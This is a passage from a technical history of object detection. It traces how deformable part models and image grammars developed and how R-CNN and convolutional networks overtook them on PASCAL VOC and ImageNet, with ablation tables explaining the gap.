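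Neither step can increase L, so the alternation settles, though not necessarily at the best model. If an early model puts a part on the hedge behind a bicycle, refitting makes that filter respond more strongly to hedges, and the part may land on the hedge again in the next round. The result therefore depends on the starting model. To build it, the program sorts the boxes by their proportions, splits them into groups and fits a rigid root filter to each group. It then places six parts (eight in later versions), one after another, over the areas where the root's positive weights are strongest. In 2013, Felzenszwalb and colleagues still listed sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

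Background windows are another problem because a single image can supply 100,000 of them. The program keeps a small working set, drops the windows that the current model easily rejects, and searches the images for others that it wrongly accepts or nearly accepts. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, with the object placements fixed, this procedure can reach the same weights as training on every window at once. In practice, they stopped after a set number of rounds. The DPM could therefore learn from a large amount of background, unlike the generative grammars of the time. It also does not need to calculate the normalising constant Z, because its scores are not probabilities.

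### How much the parts helped

In their 2008 paper, Felzenszwalb and colleagues tested the components separately on the people in the VOC 2006 photographs:

| Model | AP |
|---|---|
| Root filter only | 18% |
| Root filter, with its exact position latent in training | 24% |
| Parts without a root filter | 29% |
| Root filter and parts | 34% |

The first row is essentially the rigid HOG template of Dalal and Triggs, which had won the 2006 contest for this category with 16%. The best result published since then was 19%, and the full model nearly doubled that.

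A second test varied how far the parts could move. With the parts fixed in place, average precision was 27%. Letting them move freely by up to one HOG cell raised it to 33%, but allowing two or three cells lowered it to 31%. With a two-cell limit and a quadratic penalty on movement, average precision reached 34%.

The two tests together roughly break down the 16-point gain over the rigid template. About 6 points came from letting the program correct the position of the training boxes, 3 from the finer features in the part filters, 6 from letting the parts move and 1 from replacing a tight limit with a spring. Movement helped, but more than half of the gain came from changes that don't require movable parts. These figures cover one category in one dataset, and later ablations cast doubt on the value of parts.

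The group's later tests also show how much accuracy depended on having several root filters. For cars in VOC 2006, adding a second root filter raised AP from 48% to 58%, adding parts to a single root filter raised it to 55%, and doing both raised it to 62%. For people in VOC 2007, Felzenszwalb and colleagues report 12% with one root filter and 30% with three, which helped because desks and picture edges cut people off at different heights. Adding parts raised this to 36%, and letting the model distinguish people facing left from people facing right raised it to 42%, though that distinction added only one point without parts.

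### Results against rivals

A preliminary DPM entered the 2007 contest and had the highest AP in 6 of the 20 categories. The version in the 2008 paper would have come first in 10, though a system from Oxford that entered only six categories scored higher in five of them, including cars (43% against 40%). DPMs led 7 categories in both 2008 and 2009, and the organisers declared the system the winner in both years.

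In 2010 the DPM led only 3 categories, but Felzenszwalb and colleagues note that the three systems with a higher mAP that year all extended it with additional features, more parts or better use of context. By then the competition was largely between versions of the DPM.

The absolute scores were still low. On the 2010 photographs, the group's full system had an mAP of about 34%, with an AP of 54% for bicycles but 13% for birds and 9% for potted plants. It trailed its rivals most on cats and dogs, where the best competing entries scored about 16 points higher.

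The scoring could count a detection as a false alarm even when the detector had found the right kind of object. In VOC 2007, for example, the 20 most confident false alarms for cats were all cat faces. Each box left out the body and so failed the overlap rule.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues did use the part positions to improve the boxes. A simple regression predicted the corners of the box from the positions of the root and the parts, which raised mAP across the twenty categories of VOC 2007 from 26.3% to 26.8%. Rescoring each detection according to what else was in the photograph, so that a sofa made a car less likely, raised it further to 29.1%, a gain more than four times as large.

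### From part models to grammars

The DPM cannot reuse a part. Its model of a person consists of three templates, which seem to represent the head and shoulders, the upper body and the whole figure. Each template has its own head, which the program learns from only some of the training photographs.

Felzenszwalb and McAllester's object detection grammars, which they described in a 2010 technical report, remove this limitation. Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester, in *Object Detection with Grammar Models*, used them to build a new model of a person in 2011. These grammars have two kinds of rule. A structure rule replaces an object with a set of parts at fixed offsets, and a deformation rule lets a part move at a quadratic charge. Several structure rules for the same object act as the alternatives at an Or-node. The score of a parse is the sum of the scores of its rules and the responses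 of its filters:

score(parse) = Σ s(rules used) + Σ F · φ(filters placed)

An ordinary DPM is a small grammar of this kind, with one structure rule per template and one deformation rule per part. Larger grammars can have parts within parts and use the same part in many places. The program can still find the best parse exactly, working from the smallest parts upwards, because a part's score depends on its position relative to its parent and not on the other parts. This restriction means no rule can directly relate two parts, whereas Zhu and Mumford's grammar related two clock hands by the hinge between them.

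The person grammar has six main parts, stacked from the head and shoulders downwards. Its top level has six structure rules, one for a fully visible person and five for people whose lower parts are hidden. All six rules use the same head part.

A rule that leaves out any of the parts must add an occluder, a filter for whatever hides the rest of the person. Girshick and colleagues reasoned that whatever causes the occlusion, such as a table or the edge of the picture, has an appearance the program can learn. A tabletop below someone's chest then counts as evidence for a half-hidden person.

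Each part also comes in two mirrored subtypes, roughly for facing left and facing right. The DPM has to mirror the whole person at once, so its three templates give it six versions. In the grammar, the head can face left while the torso faces right. With the occluder's two subtypes included, the grammar has 188 versions, not counting changes in the parts' positions.

One of the top two parts has three smaller parts and the other has two. These can use finer features when the person is large enough in the photograph. Adding more of these smaller parts did not help.

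### Training a grammar with weak labels

Boxes are weak labels for a program that has to produce a complete parse. A latent SVM learns to separate people from background, but it does not penalise a parse that finds the right person and misjudges how much is visible. Girshick and colleagues therefore developed a weak-label structural SVM. For each marked person, it reduces the following loss:

loss = max over all parses of [score + error] − max over good parses of [score]

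The error is 0 if the parse's box overlaps the marked box by at least 50%, and 1 otherwise. A parse counts as good if the overlap is at least 70%.

Suppose an image shows a woman behind a desk, with a marked box around her upper body. A parse of a whole standing figure scores 2.0 but overlaps the box by only 45%, while a parse of an upper body scores 1.8 and overlaps by 85%. The loss is (2.0 + 1) − 1.8 = 1.2. Training lowers the first score and raises the second until the upper-body parse leads by at least 1. The program can therefore learn from the shape of a box which parts are visible, although nobody has labelled them.

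### The 2011 result

On people in VOC 2010, the grammar had an AP of 47.5%, compared with 44.4% for the group's own DPM, which had won that category among systems trained only on the contest's data. Rescoring with context from detectors for the other 19 categories raised the scores to 49.5% and 47.5%. The strongest rival scored 48.5% using poselets, which are detectors for pieces of the body in particular poses. Its training required extra photographs and detailed annotations of pose and visibility. The grammar, trained using only bounding boxes, scored one point lower than this rival before rescoring and one point higher afterward.

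Further tests on VOC 2007 show where the gain came from:

| Model of a person | AP |
|---|---|
| DPM, latent SVM | 42.6% |
| DPM, weak-label training | 43.2% |
| Grammar, latent SVM | 45.3% |
| Grammar, weak-label training | 46.7% |
| Same, without subtypes | 45.5% |
| Same, without the occluder | 45.5% |
| Same, without parts within parts | 40.6% |

With the same training method, the grammar beat the DPM by about 3 points, so its structure helped. The subtypes and the occluder contributed 1.2 points each. The smaller parts contributed 6.1 points, and without them the grammar did worse than the DPM. But these parts also supplied the high-resolution features, which the DPM already had, so this figure does not show that an extra level of parts is worth 6 points.

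This was a rare and real improvement on a hard benchmark. Girshick and colleagues admit that it had been "difficult to demonstrate that sophisticated compositional models lead to performance advantages" on tests like VOC. A year earlier, Felzenszwalb and colleagues had observed that simple models usually beat elaborate ones in speech recognition and machine translation too. They suspected that training was the cause, since a richer model has more hidden quantities to infer and more ways to settle on a bad solution. So they enriched their model in small steps and kept only changes that maintained its performance.

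The person grammar was one such step, and it took a lot of human effort to cover one category out of twenty. Girshick and colleagues chose the six parts, the visibility rules and the occluder by hand, after studying what the DPM had learned about people. A sofa or a bird would have needed a new design, and they called learning the structure automatically a significant challenge for future work. Two years later, Girshick was the lead author of R-CNN, a detector that used a convolutional network and no explicit parts.

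## When did deep networks overtake part models, and by how much?

Deep networks won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012, and in November 2013 a deep network called R-CNN overtook the best part model in detection. Its first version had an mAP of 43.5% on the VOC 2010 photographs, compared with 40.4% for the best part model and 33.4% for the standard DPM. A revision within a year raised R-CNN's mAP to 53.7%.

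### Slow progress on PASCAL VOC

The best mAP in the VOC detection contest rose from 28% in 2009 to 37% in 2010 and 41% in 2011, and stayed there in 2012. The photographs changed for most of these years, so the gains are only roughly comparable. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) notes that the winners in 2010 and 2011 combined several kinds of hand-designed features and relied heavily on context. The extra features improved mAP by at most a tenth, and each new one helped less than the last.

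Part models had already lost the lead by then. The 2012 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, grouped similar neighbouring pixels to find boxes that might contain an object, then classified each box by the local patterns inside it. It used neither movable parts nor a deep network. The runner-up, from Oxford, used a DPM only to pick 100 candidate boxes, which a second program rescored with other features.

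The high point for part models came in 2013, when Fidler, Mottaghi and colleagues, in *Bottom-up Segmentation for Top-down Detection*, combined a DPM with a program that outlines likely objects. Yuille was one of the authors. Their detector, segDPM, scores a box as follows:

score = DPM score + max over h of [w · φ(box, h)]

Here h is one of the outlines proposed for that category, or no outline. The features φ measure how much of the outline lies inside the box, how much background the box contains, and how tightly the box fits. If 900 of an outline's 1,000 pixels lie inside the box, the first measure is 0.9. Training sets the weights w separately for each category. Images had only one outline on average, and where there was none, the detector used the ordinary DPM score.

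On the VOC 2010 test photographs, the outlines raised mAP from 29.9% to 36.6%. Scores rose by about 20 points each for cats and dogs and by 16 for birds, but fell by 3 for bicycles. Rescoring with context raised mAP further, to 40.4%. The best 2010 contest entry had scored 36.8%, and a three-level model from MIT and UCLA, in which parts contained smaller parts, had scored 36.0%.

This was a clear improvement, though most of it did not come from the parts. In Fidler and colleagues' validation tests, a rigid template with outlines scored 30.8%, while a full DPM without outlines scored 26.6%.

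### AlexNet's victory and the doubts about detection

AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers, then two layers of 4,096 units each, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer. A final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network was trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues mention two techniques that helped. One is an efficient program for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that can do many multiplications at once. The other is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network is less likely to memorise its examples.

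The ImageNet classification winners from 2010 to 2014 were:

| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | convolutional network | 6.7% |

In 2012, AlexNet missed about one image in six, and training on additional ImageNet photographs reduced its error to 15.3%. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner the year before.

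AlexNet's main rivals in classification summarised the local patterns in an image and used no parts or springs. But it did compete against the DPM in a smaller contest for localisation, where a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. The second- and third-placed teams, from Oxford and Tokyo, used the DPM to find their boxes and had errors of 50.0% and 53.6%. AlexNet predicted the box's position directly and had an error of 34.2%.

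AlexNet led partly because it named more objects correctly, but it also seems to have been better at placing boxes around them. The teams' classification and localisation scores imply that it correctly boxed roughly 79% of the objects it named correctly, compared with 68% for Oxford.

Many detection researchers still weren't convinced. At a workshop on the contest in 2012, they argued about whether the result would carry over to detection on VOC. There were good reasons for doubt:

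- Many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the centre, and a program gets five guesses. A VOC detector has to find every object in a cluttered scene, and false alarms lower its score.
- AlexNet has 60 million weights to learn. The VOC 2012 training set, not counting the photographs reserved for tuning, contained only 13,609 marked objects.
- Researchers had used convolutional networks as sliding-window detectors for two decades, but mostly for narrow categories such as faces and pedestrians. Running a network as large as AlexNet on every window would have taken far too much computation.

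One early result supported the sceptics. Girshick and colleagues report that a deep network by Szegedy and colleagues, which predicted bounding boxes by regression, scored 30.5% on VOC 2007, compared with 33.7% for the DPM.

### How R-CNN detects objects

R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", avoids the cost of a sliding window by running the network only on promising boxes. It processes a photograph in six steps:

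1. A program called selective search proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object of any kind. This is the method the Amsterdam team had used. On VOC, the proposals cover about 98% of the real objects.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes the contents of each box, with a little of the surroundings, into a square of 227 × 227 pixels.
3. A network with AlexNet's design converts each square into a list of 4,096 numbers.
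4. For each category, a linear SVM scores this list, just as a DPM template scores HOG features.
5. Within each category, R-CNN discards any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 30%.
6. A regression corrects the position and size of each remaining box.

The regression uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer to predict a shift d and a stretch s. Horizontally, the correction is:

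new centre = old centre + d × old width

new width = old width × exp(s)

If a box 100 pixels wide cuts off a dog's tail, the regression might predict d = 0.1 and s = 0.2. The centre then moves 10 pixels to the right and the box becomes 122 pixels wide. The same formulas apply vertically.

Girshick and colleagues first pretrained the network on the ImageNet classification photographs, which need a label for each image but no boxes. They then replaced the 1,000-output final layer with one that had 21 outputs, for the twenty VOC categories and the background. Finally, they fine-tuned the network by continuing to train it on proposals from VOC photographs, at a tenth of the original step size to avoid erasing what it had already learned.

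During fine-tuning, any proposal that overlaps a marked object by at least half counts as an example of that object. This gives the network about 30 times as many examples as the marked boxes alone. The researchers suspected that the network needed these extra examples to avoid memorising the small training set.

R-CNN was not trained end to end. Selective search did not learn from the detection error, and the SVMs and the box regression were each trained separately, after the network. Replacing the SVMs with the network's own output lowered mAP on VOC 2007 from 54.2% to 50.9%.

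Much of this machinery came from the DPM, including the linear SVMs, the search for background windows that the detector wrongly accepts, and the use of regression to correct the box. The R-CNN paper describes classical computer vision and deep learning as "natural and inevitable partners". Girshick had helped to develop both the DPM and the person grammar, so a badly run DPM baseline probably doesn't explain R-CNN's lead.

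R-CNN also achieved the grammar researchers' aim of sharing computation between categories, since every category uses the same network. Computing the proposals and features took 13 seconds per image on a GPU, or 53 seconds on a CPU, regardless of the number of categories. Scoring 100,000 categories would have added only about 10 seconds. An earlier attempt to run DPMs for 10,000 categories used approximations to save time, but still took five minutes per image and reached an mAP of about 16%.

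### The size of the gap

These are the results for the revised R-CNN and the part models:

| Detector | mAP, VOC 2007 | mAP, VOC 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| DPM, latest version | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| segDPM | – | 40.4% |
| R-CNN without fine-tuning | 46.2% | – |
| R-CNN with fine-tuning | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| Same, with box regression | 58.5% | 53.7% |
| Same, with a 16-layer network | 66.0% | – |

In the third row, a network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, with new SVMs on top, beat the DPM by 12.5 points, which largely settled the workshop argument. Fine-tuning added another 8.0 points. Box regression added 4.3, whereas the DPM's version had added half a point. The 16-layer network, a newer design from Oxford, added 7.5 points but took about seven times as long to run.

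The largest gains were again for animals. On VOC 2007, average precision rose from 10% to 57% for birds, from 13% to 61% for dogs and from 23% to 68% for cats. For bicycles, one of the DPM's best categories, it rose from 60% to 73%. The first version of R-CNN had an mAP of 48.0% on these photographs and scored lower than the DPM on buses and horses, but the revised version scored higher than the DPM in every category.

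The comparison on VOC 2010 was unequal in two ways. Both part models used context rescoring, while R-CNN scored each box on its own, so the table understates R-CNN's lead as a detector of single objects. But R-CNN had also learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs that the DPM did not use. VOC's rules allowed outside data in a separate track, but the scores reflect this extra data as well as the network's design.

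The extra data overlapped very little with the test set. Girshick and colleagues searched ImageNet for copies of the 4,952 VOC 2007 test photographs and found 38 near-duplicates, less than 1%.

The gap in segmentation, where a program labels every pixel, was much smaller at first. R-CNN's features scored 47.9% on VOC 2011, and the best existing system scored 47.6%. R-CNN's developers considered this a probable tie, and they had not fine-tuned the network for segmentation.

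### How quickly part models disappeared from the contests

The Amsterdam team won the first ImageNet detection contest, held shortly before R-CNN appeared in 2013, with an mAP of 22.6%. Its system used mostly hand-designed features and a convolutional network that rescored the results. A network from Toronto scored 11.5%. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) also lists an entry from Sun Yat-sen University called "DPM without context", which scored 10.5%. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test images.

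By 2014, nearly all the teams used convolutional networks. Among those that used only the supplied data, the National University of Singapore won the detection task with a system based on R-CNN, which scored 37.2% mAP according to ImageNet. Google's GoogLeNet won the track that allowed outside data with 43.9%, almost double the previous year's winning score. In Russakovsky and colleagues' list of the 2014 detection teams, only the one led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology still cited the DPM. It also cited R-CNN, and scored 28.9%.

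Sun Yat-sen University also switched from a DPM to a deep network. Its 2015 ImageNet entry, which used the same 16-layer network that had improved R-CNN, scored 40.2%, nearly four times its DPM's score two years earlier.

These scores are now of historical interest only. Researchers moved on to COCO, a benchmark that also rewards boxes much tighter than VOC's 50% overlap threshold requires, so its scores can't be compared directly with those above. Current detectors and segmenters no longer need a fixed list of categories. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a photograph or video.

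## Which component held part models back?

The DPM's weakest component was its hand-designed features. When researchers kept the parts and springs but replaced HOG with features from a convolutional network, mAP on VOC 2007 rose by about 10 points. That is half of R-CNN's lead over the DPM when R-CNN runs without box regression. The springs mattered less than the DPM's success had suggested, and extra training photographs did little to improve detectors built on HOG.

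The evidence comes from experiments that change one component of a detector and keep the rest.

### Do the parts need to move?

A DPM can handle a cat that is curled up, stretched out or facing the camera by moving the parts of one template or by switching to another. The standard DPM chooses its templates crudely, by sorting the training boxes according to their proportions and adding mirror images. A sleeping cat and a cat's face can end up in the same group because both have square boxes.

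Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012), in *How important are “Deformable Parts” in the Deformable Parts Model?*, sorted the examples by appearance instead, with 15 groups:

| Model | mAP |
|---|---|
| Original DPM | 32% |
| 15 appearance groups, parts can move | 35% |
| 15 appearance groups, parts fixed | 31% |

With its parts fixed, the new model came within a point of the original DPM. A larger and better-chosen set of rigid alternatives could therefore replace most of the benefit of the springs. Letting parts move on springs still added 4 points to the improved model, compared with 7 in the 2008 ablation on photographs of people.

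Fixing the parts in place doesn't remove them. The part filters still capture finer detail than the root filter does, so this experiment tests the effect of letting parts move, not the effect of having parts.

### Would more photographs have helped?

VOC's training sets were small, so the DPM might simply have lacked examples. Xiangxin Zhu (not the Zhu of the image grammars), Vondrick and colleagues tested this in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015). They collected 81,075 marked objects in 11 VOC categories, where the official 2010 set has 6,167. They searched Flickr with the VOC organisers' keywords and paid online workers to draw the boxes. As a check, they showed pairs of horses, one from each collection, to one person, who preferred the official example 49% of the time.

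They began with rigid HOG templates that had no parts. A detector of this kind scores a window with every template and keeps the highest result:

score = max over m of [wₘ · φ + bₘ]

Here φ is the list of HOG features in the window, wₘ is the m-th template, and bₘ is a constant that makes the templates' scores comparable.

Extra data sometimes made these detectors worse. One cause was that most of them used a single value of C, the constant that sets how heavily errors count in the SVM's training loss. Doubling the number of object windows roughly doubles their total penalty, so a value that suits a small training set causes overfitting on a large one. Zhu and colleagues had to choose C separately for each amount of data.

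The loss also gives too much influence to unusual examples. An object window that the template can't fit, scoring −4, adds ten times as much to the loss as one that scores 0.5, and can pull the template away from typical cases. In one test, a face template trained on every viewpoint made 900 errors on the training images, while one trained only on frontal faces made 470 on the same images, even though its loss was higher.

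Once Zhu and colleagues had dealt with these problems, accuracy rose with more data but soon levelled off, at around ten templates per category and 100 examples per template. Each further tenfold increase in data added roughly the same small number of points. They extended the steepest curve, which was for motorbikes, and calculated that reaching an AP of 95% would take 10¹² examples. HOG may also discard so much information that no amount of data would produce such a score.

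### A DPM as a vast set of templates

HOG could not be the only cause of this ceiling, because part models did better with the same features. Zhu and colleagues explain why by treating a DPM as an enormous set of rigid templates. Suppose every part is fixed at a particular position. The part filters, pasted in at those positions, then add up to one rigid template, and the springs' penalty becomes a constant. If z stands for an arrangement of the parts, the DPM's score is:

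score = max over z of [w(z) · φ + b(z)]

This formula has the same form as the previous one, but with about 10²⁰ arrangements instead of ten templates. A bicycle with its front wheel one cell higher has its own template, and the DPM doesn't need 100 photographs of such bicycles to learn it, because it builds that template from the same wheel filter as all the others.

A DPM might gain from sharing weights between arrangements, or from covering arrangements that never occurred in training. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues built a model that shares parts but allows only the arrangements found in the training photographs. These are the AP scores:

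| Model | Faces | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 76% | 56% |
| Inferred parts, only arrangements seen in training | 78.5% | 64% |
| Inferred parts, any arrangement (standard DPM) | 79% | 63% |
| Parts labelled by people, only arrangements seen in training | 85% | – |
| Parts labelled by people, any arrangement | 91% | – |

When the program had to infer the parts, sharing them accounted for nearly all the gain, and unseen arrangements added almost nothing. One reason may be that the 2,000 training buses had fewer than 500 distinct arrangements between them.

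Placing parts at facial landmarks that people had marked changed the result. Allowing arrangements not seen in training added 6 points, and the full model reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces. Zhu and colleagues estimate that rigid templates would need 10¹⁰ faces to match it. This is the best evidence in these studies for the grammar researchers' belief that good parts reduce the need for data. But faces are an easy case because, unlike sofas, they all have the same parts in nearly the same places.

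The performance of part models levelled off too. A DPM has a fixed number of weights however many photographs it is trained on, and combining several DPMs did not prevent the plateau. Zhu and colleagues also built a DPM with 2,000 preferred arrangements of its parts. It ran almost as fast as a standard DPM with six templates but did not detect objects significantly better.

They forecast that the largest gains would come from "improved representations and learning algorithms that can make efficient use of large datasets", which fairly describes what convolutional networks provided. But they thought the most promising directions were sharing parts, composing them and labelling them more cleanly. They doubted that better features were the main answer, because they had obtained substantial gains without changing HOG.

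### Replacing one stage with people

Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, looked for the weakest stage by having people do the work of one or more stages of a detector. They divided a DPM-style person detector into four stages:

1. Feature extraction turns pixels into measurements such as gradients.
2. Part detection decides whether a small patch shows a head, a leg or some other part.
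3. The spatial model decides whether the detected parts are arranged like a person.
4. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes around the same person. When people did this stage, they could also use context from the rest of the image.

The test images were 100 photographs from VOC 2007 and 50 from INRIA, an easier collection of pedestrians. The researchers rescaled the photographs so that all the faces were the same size, which reduced the number of windows people had to examine. The fully automatic detector had an AP of 46% on the VOC photographs and 71% on INRIA.

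Online workers replaced the part detector by judging small patches in random order, so they could not use the surroundings as a clue. Ten workers judged each patch. The program then marked the photograph with coloured patches, such as red for heads and blue for torsos, and made them brighter where more workers agreed. Other workers replaced the spatial model. They saw only the coloured patches and judged whether these formed a person.

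Part detection was the weakest stage. On the VOC photographs, having people detect the parts instead of the model raised AP by up to 24 points, and having them suppress duplicates, with context, raised it by up to 15. Having people judge the spatial arrangement made no consistent difference. The model's springs were already about as good as people at judging it, at least from the information in the coloured patches.

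This result is hard to reconcile with the face experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where allowing unseen arrangements added 6 points. They also report that springs joining the landmarks in a tree worked significantly better than springs joining every part to one root. The two studies may both be right about their own cases, since precise landmarks on a face give a spatial model more information than coarse patches labelled "arm" or "leg". Parikh and Zitnick warn that the spatial model could matter more when the part detectors are weaker.

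Their experiment cannot fully separate part detection from feature extraction, because a person looking at a patch does both. But they also limited what the workers could see. Removing colour or lowering the resolution had no significant effect on accuracy. Showing only normalised gradients, which are close to what HOG records, reduced accuracy significantly, particularly on the VOC photographs. So HOG probably discarded information that people use to recognise a leg.

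Another of Parikh and Zitnick's experiments, described in *Human-Debugging of Machines*, supports this reading. People classified images using the same feature values that a learning algorithm receives, drawn as abstract patterns so that nobody could tell what the image showed. They learned the categories no better than standard algorithms, and extra examples didn't help them much. The choice of features affected accuracy more than either the learning algorithm or the amount of data.

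### How a DPM becomes a convolutional network

*Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) directly tested whether features held part models back by giving a DPM better ones. It also proved that the DPM's search for the best placement is itself a convolutional network, in which each step of the search is a layer.

Sliding the root filter and eight part filters over the features is already a convolution, and it produces nine grids of scores.

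**The distance transform becomes pooling.** Ordinary max pooling replaces each value with the largest one within k positions. The distance transform takes the largest value anywhere, after subtracting a charge d for the distance:

max pooling: M(p) = max of f(q) over all q within k positions of p

distance transform: D(p) = max over all q of [f(q) − d(p − q)]

If d is zero within k positions and infinite beyond that, D is the same as M. Max pooling is thus a spring with no resistance up to a hard stop. The DPM's quadratic spring has a gradual resistance, which training can adjust for each part. For the bicycle wheel in the earlier example, the two operations give:

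| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Max pooling, k = 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance transform, d = dx² | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

**The anchors become a second convolution.** The program stacks the root's scores and the pooled part scores, then applies what Girshick and colleagues call an object geometry filter. This filter is zero except for a single 1 per part, at that part's anchor. If the wheel belongs six cells to the right of the root and four down, its 1 sits at that offset. The convolution then adds each part's score at its anchor to the root's score.

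The choice among templates for different views becomes a maximum over their scores, which the network outputs. Researchers had recently introduced the same operation into neural networks as "maxout".

The result is exact, and the same method works for object detection grammars, including the 2011 person grammar. The method requires a search that finds the best answer in a fixed number of steps. Models with closed loops of relations, such as a clock model whose hands are tied both to the dial and to each other, generally need repeated approximate searches, so they have no exact equivalent of this kind.

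In a standard DPM, the designers fix the zeros and ones of the geometry filter, but Girshick and colleagues point out that a program could learn them instead. A DPM was already a small network with hand-designed inputs and several hand-set connections, so explicit parts never ruled out end-to-end training.

### Learned features, with and without parts

For their experiments, Girshick and colleagues took the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet classification, and left their weights unchanged. They then trained a DPM on the output in the usual way. On VOC 2007, the scores were:

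| Features | Explicit parts | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Learned | none | 43.3% |
| Learned | 4 | 44.2% |
| Learned | 8 | 44.4% |
| Learned, with 3×3 max pooling | none | 45.2% |

Switching from HOG to learned features added 18.1 points without parts and 10.7 with them. Adding eight parts gained 8.5 points with HOG but only 1.1 with learned features. Rigid templates on learned features beat the full DPM on HOG by almost 10 points, which contradicts Zhu and colleagues, who doubted the value of better features.

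Explicit parts probably added so little because the network had already learned features that acted as parts. Among the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Girshick and colleagues found one that responded to human faces, one to cats' heads and one to the upper-left quarter of a circle. They therefore tried max pooling over each 3×3 neighbourhood, which lets each feature move by one cell, and trained rigid templates on the result. These templates scored higher than any version with explicit parts. In effect, each template specified where the network's own parts should be, and all twenty categories shared those parts, as the grammar researchers had wanted.

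The comparison with HOG was not perfectly controlled. Girshick and colleagues changed the training procedure for the learned features, most importantly by using badly placed boxes on real objects as negative examples. Without that change, the best version lost 6.3 points. The HOG detectors in the table used the standard procedure.

Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2014), in *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model…*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained both kinds of detector in the same ways. Their model has nine parts in a 3×3 grid. They cite Parikh and Zitnick's finding as their reason for working on part detection and duplicate suppression. Their mAP scores on VOC 2007 were:

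| Features and training | No parts | With parts | Gain from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, standard training | 22.8% | 30.7% | 7.9 |
| HOG, suppression included in training | 23.9% | 33.2% | 9.3 |
| Learned, standard training | 38.7% | 40.8% | 2.1 |
| Learned, suppression included in training | 40.3% | 43.3% | 3.0 |
| Learned, all stages trained together | 43.1% | 46.5% | 3.4 |

With standard training and parts, learned features added 10.1 points, close to the other group's 10.7. *Deformable Part Models with CNN Features*, by Savalle and colleagues (2014), reports a larger gain of 14.5 points from the same substitution. Three groups found a large effect, and the best-controlled estimate is about 10 points.

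Including suppression in training corrects cases where suppression deletes the right box. Suppose a person is standing in full view, and both the whole-body and upper-body templates respond. If the upper-body box scores higher, suppression deletes the whole-body box, which is the correct one. Standard training can't treat all upper-body boxes as errors, because they are correct for people behind desks. Wan and colleagues compare the boxes that survive suppression with the correct ones in the same photograph, and adjust the scores until the correct box ranks highest. In models with parts, this training added 2.5 points for both kinds of features. Better part detection therefore helped more than better suppression, as expected from the experiments with human workers, though both improvements were much smaller than the gains people achieved.

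Girshick and colleagues found that adding parts to learned features gained 1.1 points, while Wan and colleagues found a gain of between 2.1 and 3.4. One likely reason for the difference is that Girshick and colleagues used coarser features. Neighbouring feature cells in their system are 16 pixels apart in the image, so a part can only move in steps of that size. Wan and colleagues halved this distance. Parts also helped most when the network's features were trained to suit them, which Girshick and colleagues did not try. Even the highest estimate is less than half of what parts added to HOG.

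### The rest of the gap

With all twenty categories trained together, Wan and colleagues' detector reached 46.9%, still well short of R-CNN's 54.2%. R-CNN's own results, with and without fine-tuning and its two fully connected layers of 4,096 units, help to locate the difference:

| R-CNN's best score using | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers only | 44.2% | 47.3% |
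| Fully connected layers as well | 46.2% | 54.2% |

The extra layers alone added 2.0 points and fine-tuning alone added 3.1, but the two together added 10.0. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from fine-tuning a deeper network for detection.

The part models performed about as well as versions of R-CNN with similar layers. Wan and colleagues' model scored 46.9%, against 47.3% for fine-tuned R-CNN. Without fine-tuning, the best detector that Girshick and colleagues built from a DPM scored 45.2% against R-CNN's 44.2%, and ran about 20 times as fast. It was much better at finding people (54% against 42%) and bottles (35% against 23%), but worse at finding cats (40% against 49%). R-CNN depends on separating an object from its background before classifying it, which is probably easier for a cat than for a bottle. The DPM's structure did not prevent it from matching a convolutional network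 of similar depth, but it gave no overall advantage.

Explicit parts did have an indirect drawback, because they led the 2014 hybrids to leave out the fully connected layers. *End-to-End Learning of Latent Deformable Part-based Representations for Object Detection*, by Mordan, Thome and colleagues, explains that those layers lose the fine positional detail that movable parts need. Later networks that preserve position throughout removed this conflict. In the same paper, adding movable parts to one of these networks raised mAP on VOC 2007 from 74.1% to 75.8%. The full system, which also used the part positions to correct the bounding box, reached 76.5% but took about three times as long per image. A gain of about two points is in line with the 2014 results. At a stricter overlap threshold of 75%, the full system gained 5.9 points, so VOC's lenient threshold hid some of the benefit.

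None of these experiments separates the effect of learned features from the effect of the ImageNet photographs used to learn them. The DPM could not have used those photographs to improve its features, because HOG has no weights to train. They probably would not have helped much as extra examples for its templates either, because HOG detectors levelled off quickly as training data was added in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

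## How much did hardware, labels and research habits decide the outcome?

Graphics chips and cheap image labels largely determined when convolutional networks won, but they probably weren't why grammars lost. Before 2012, ordinary processors suited grammars better than neural networks, and vision reviewers preferred carefully designed models. Even so, image grammars produced few competitive results.

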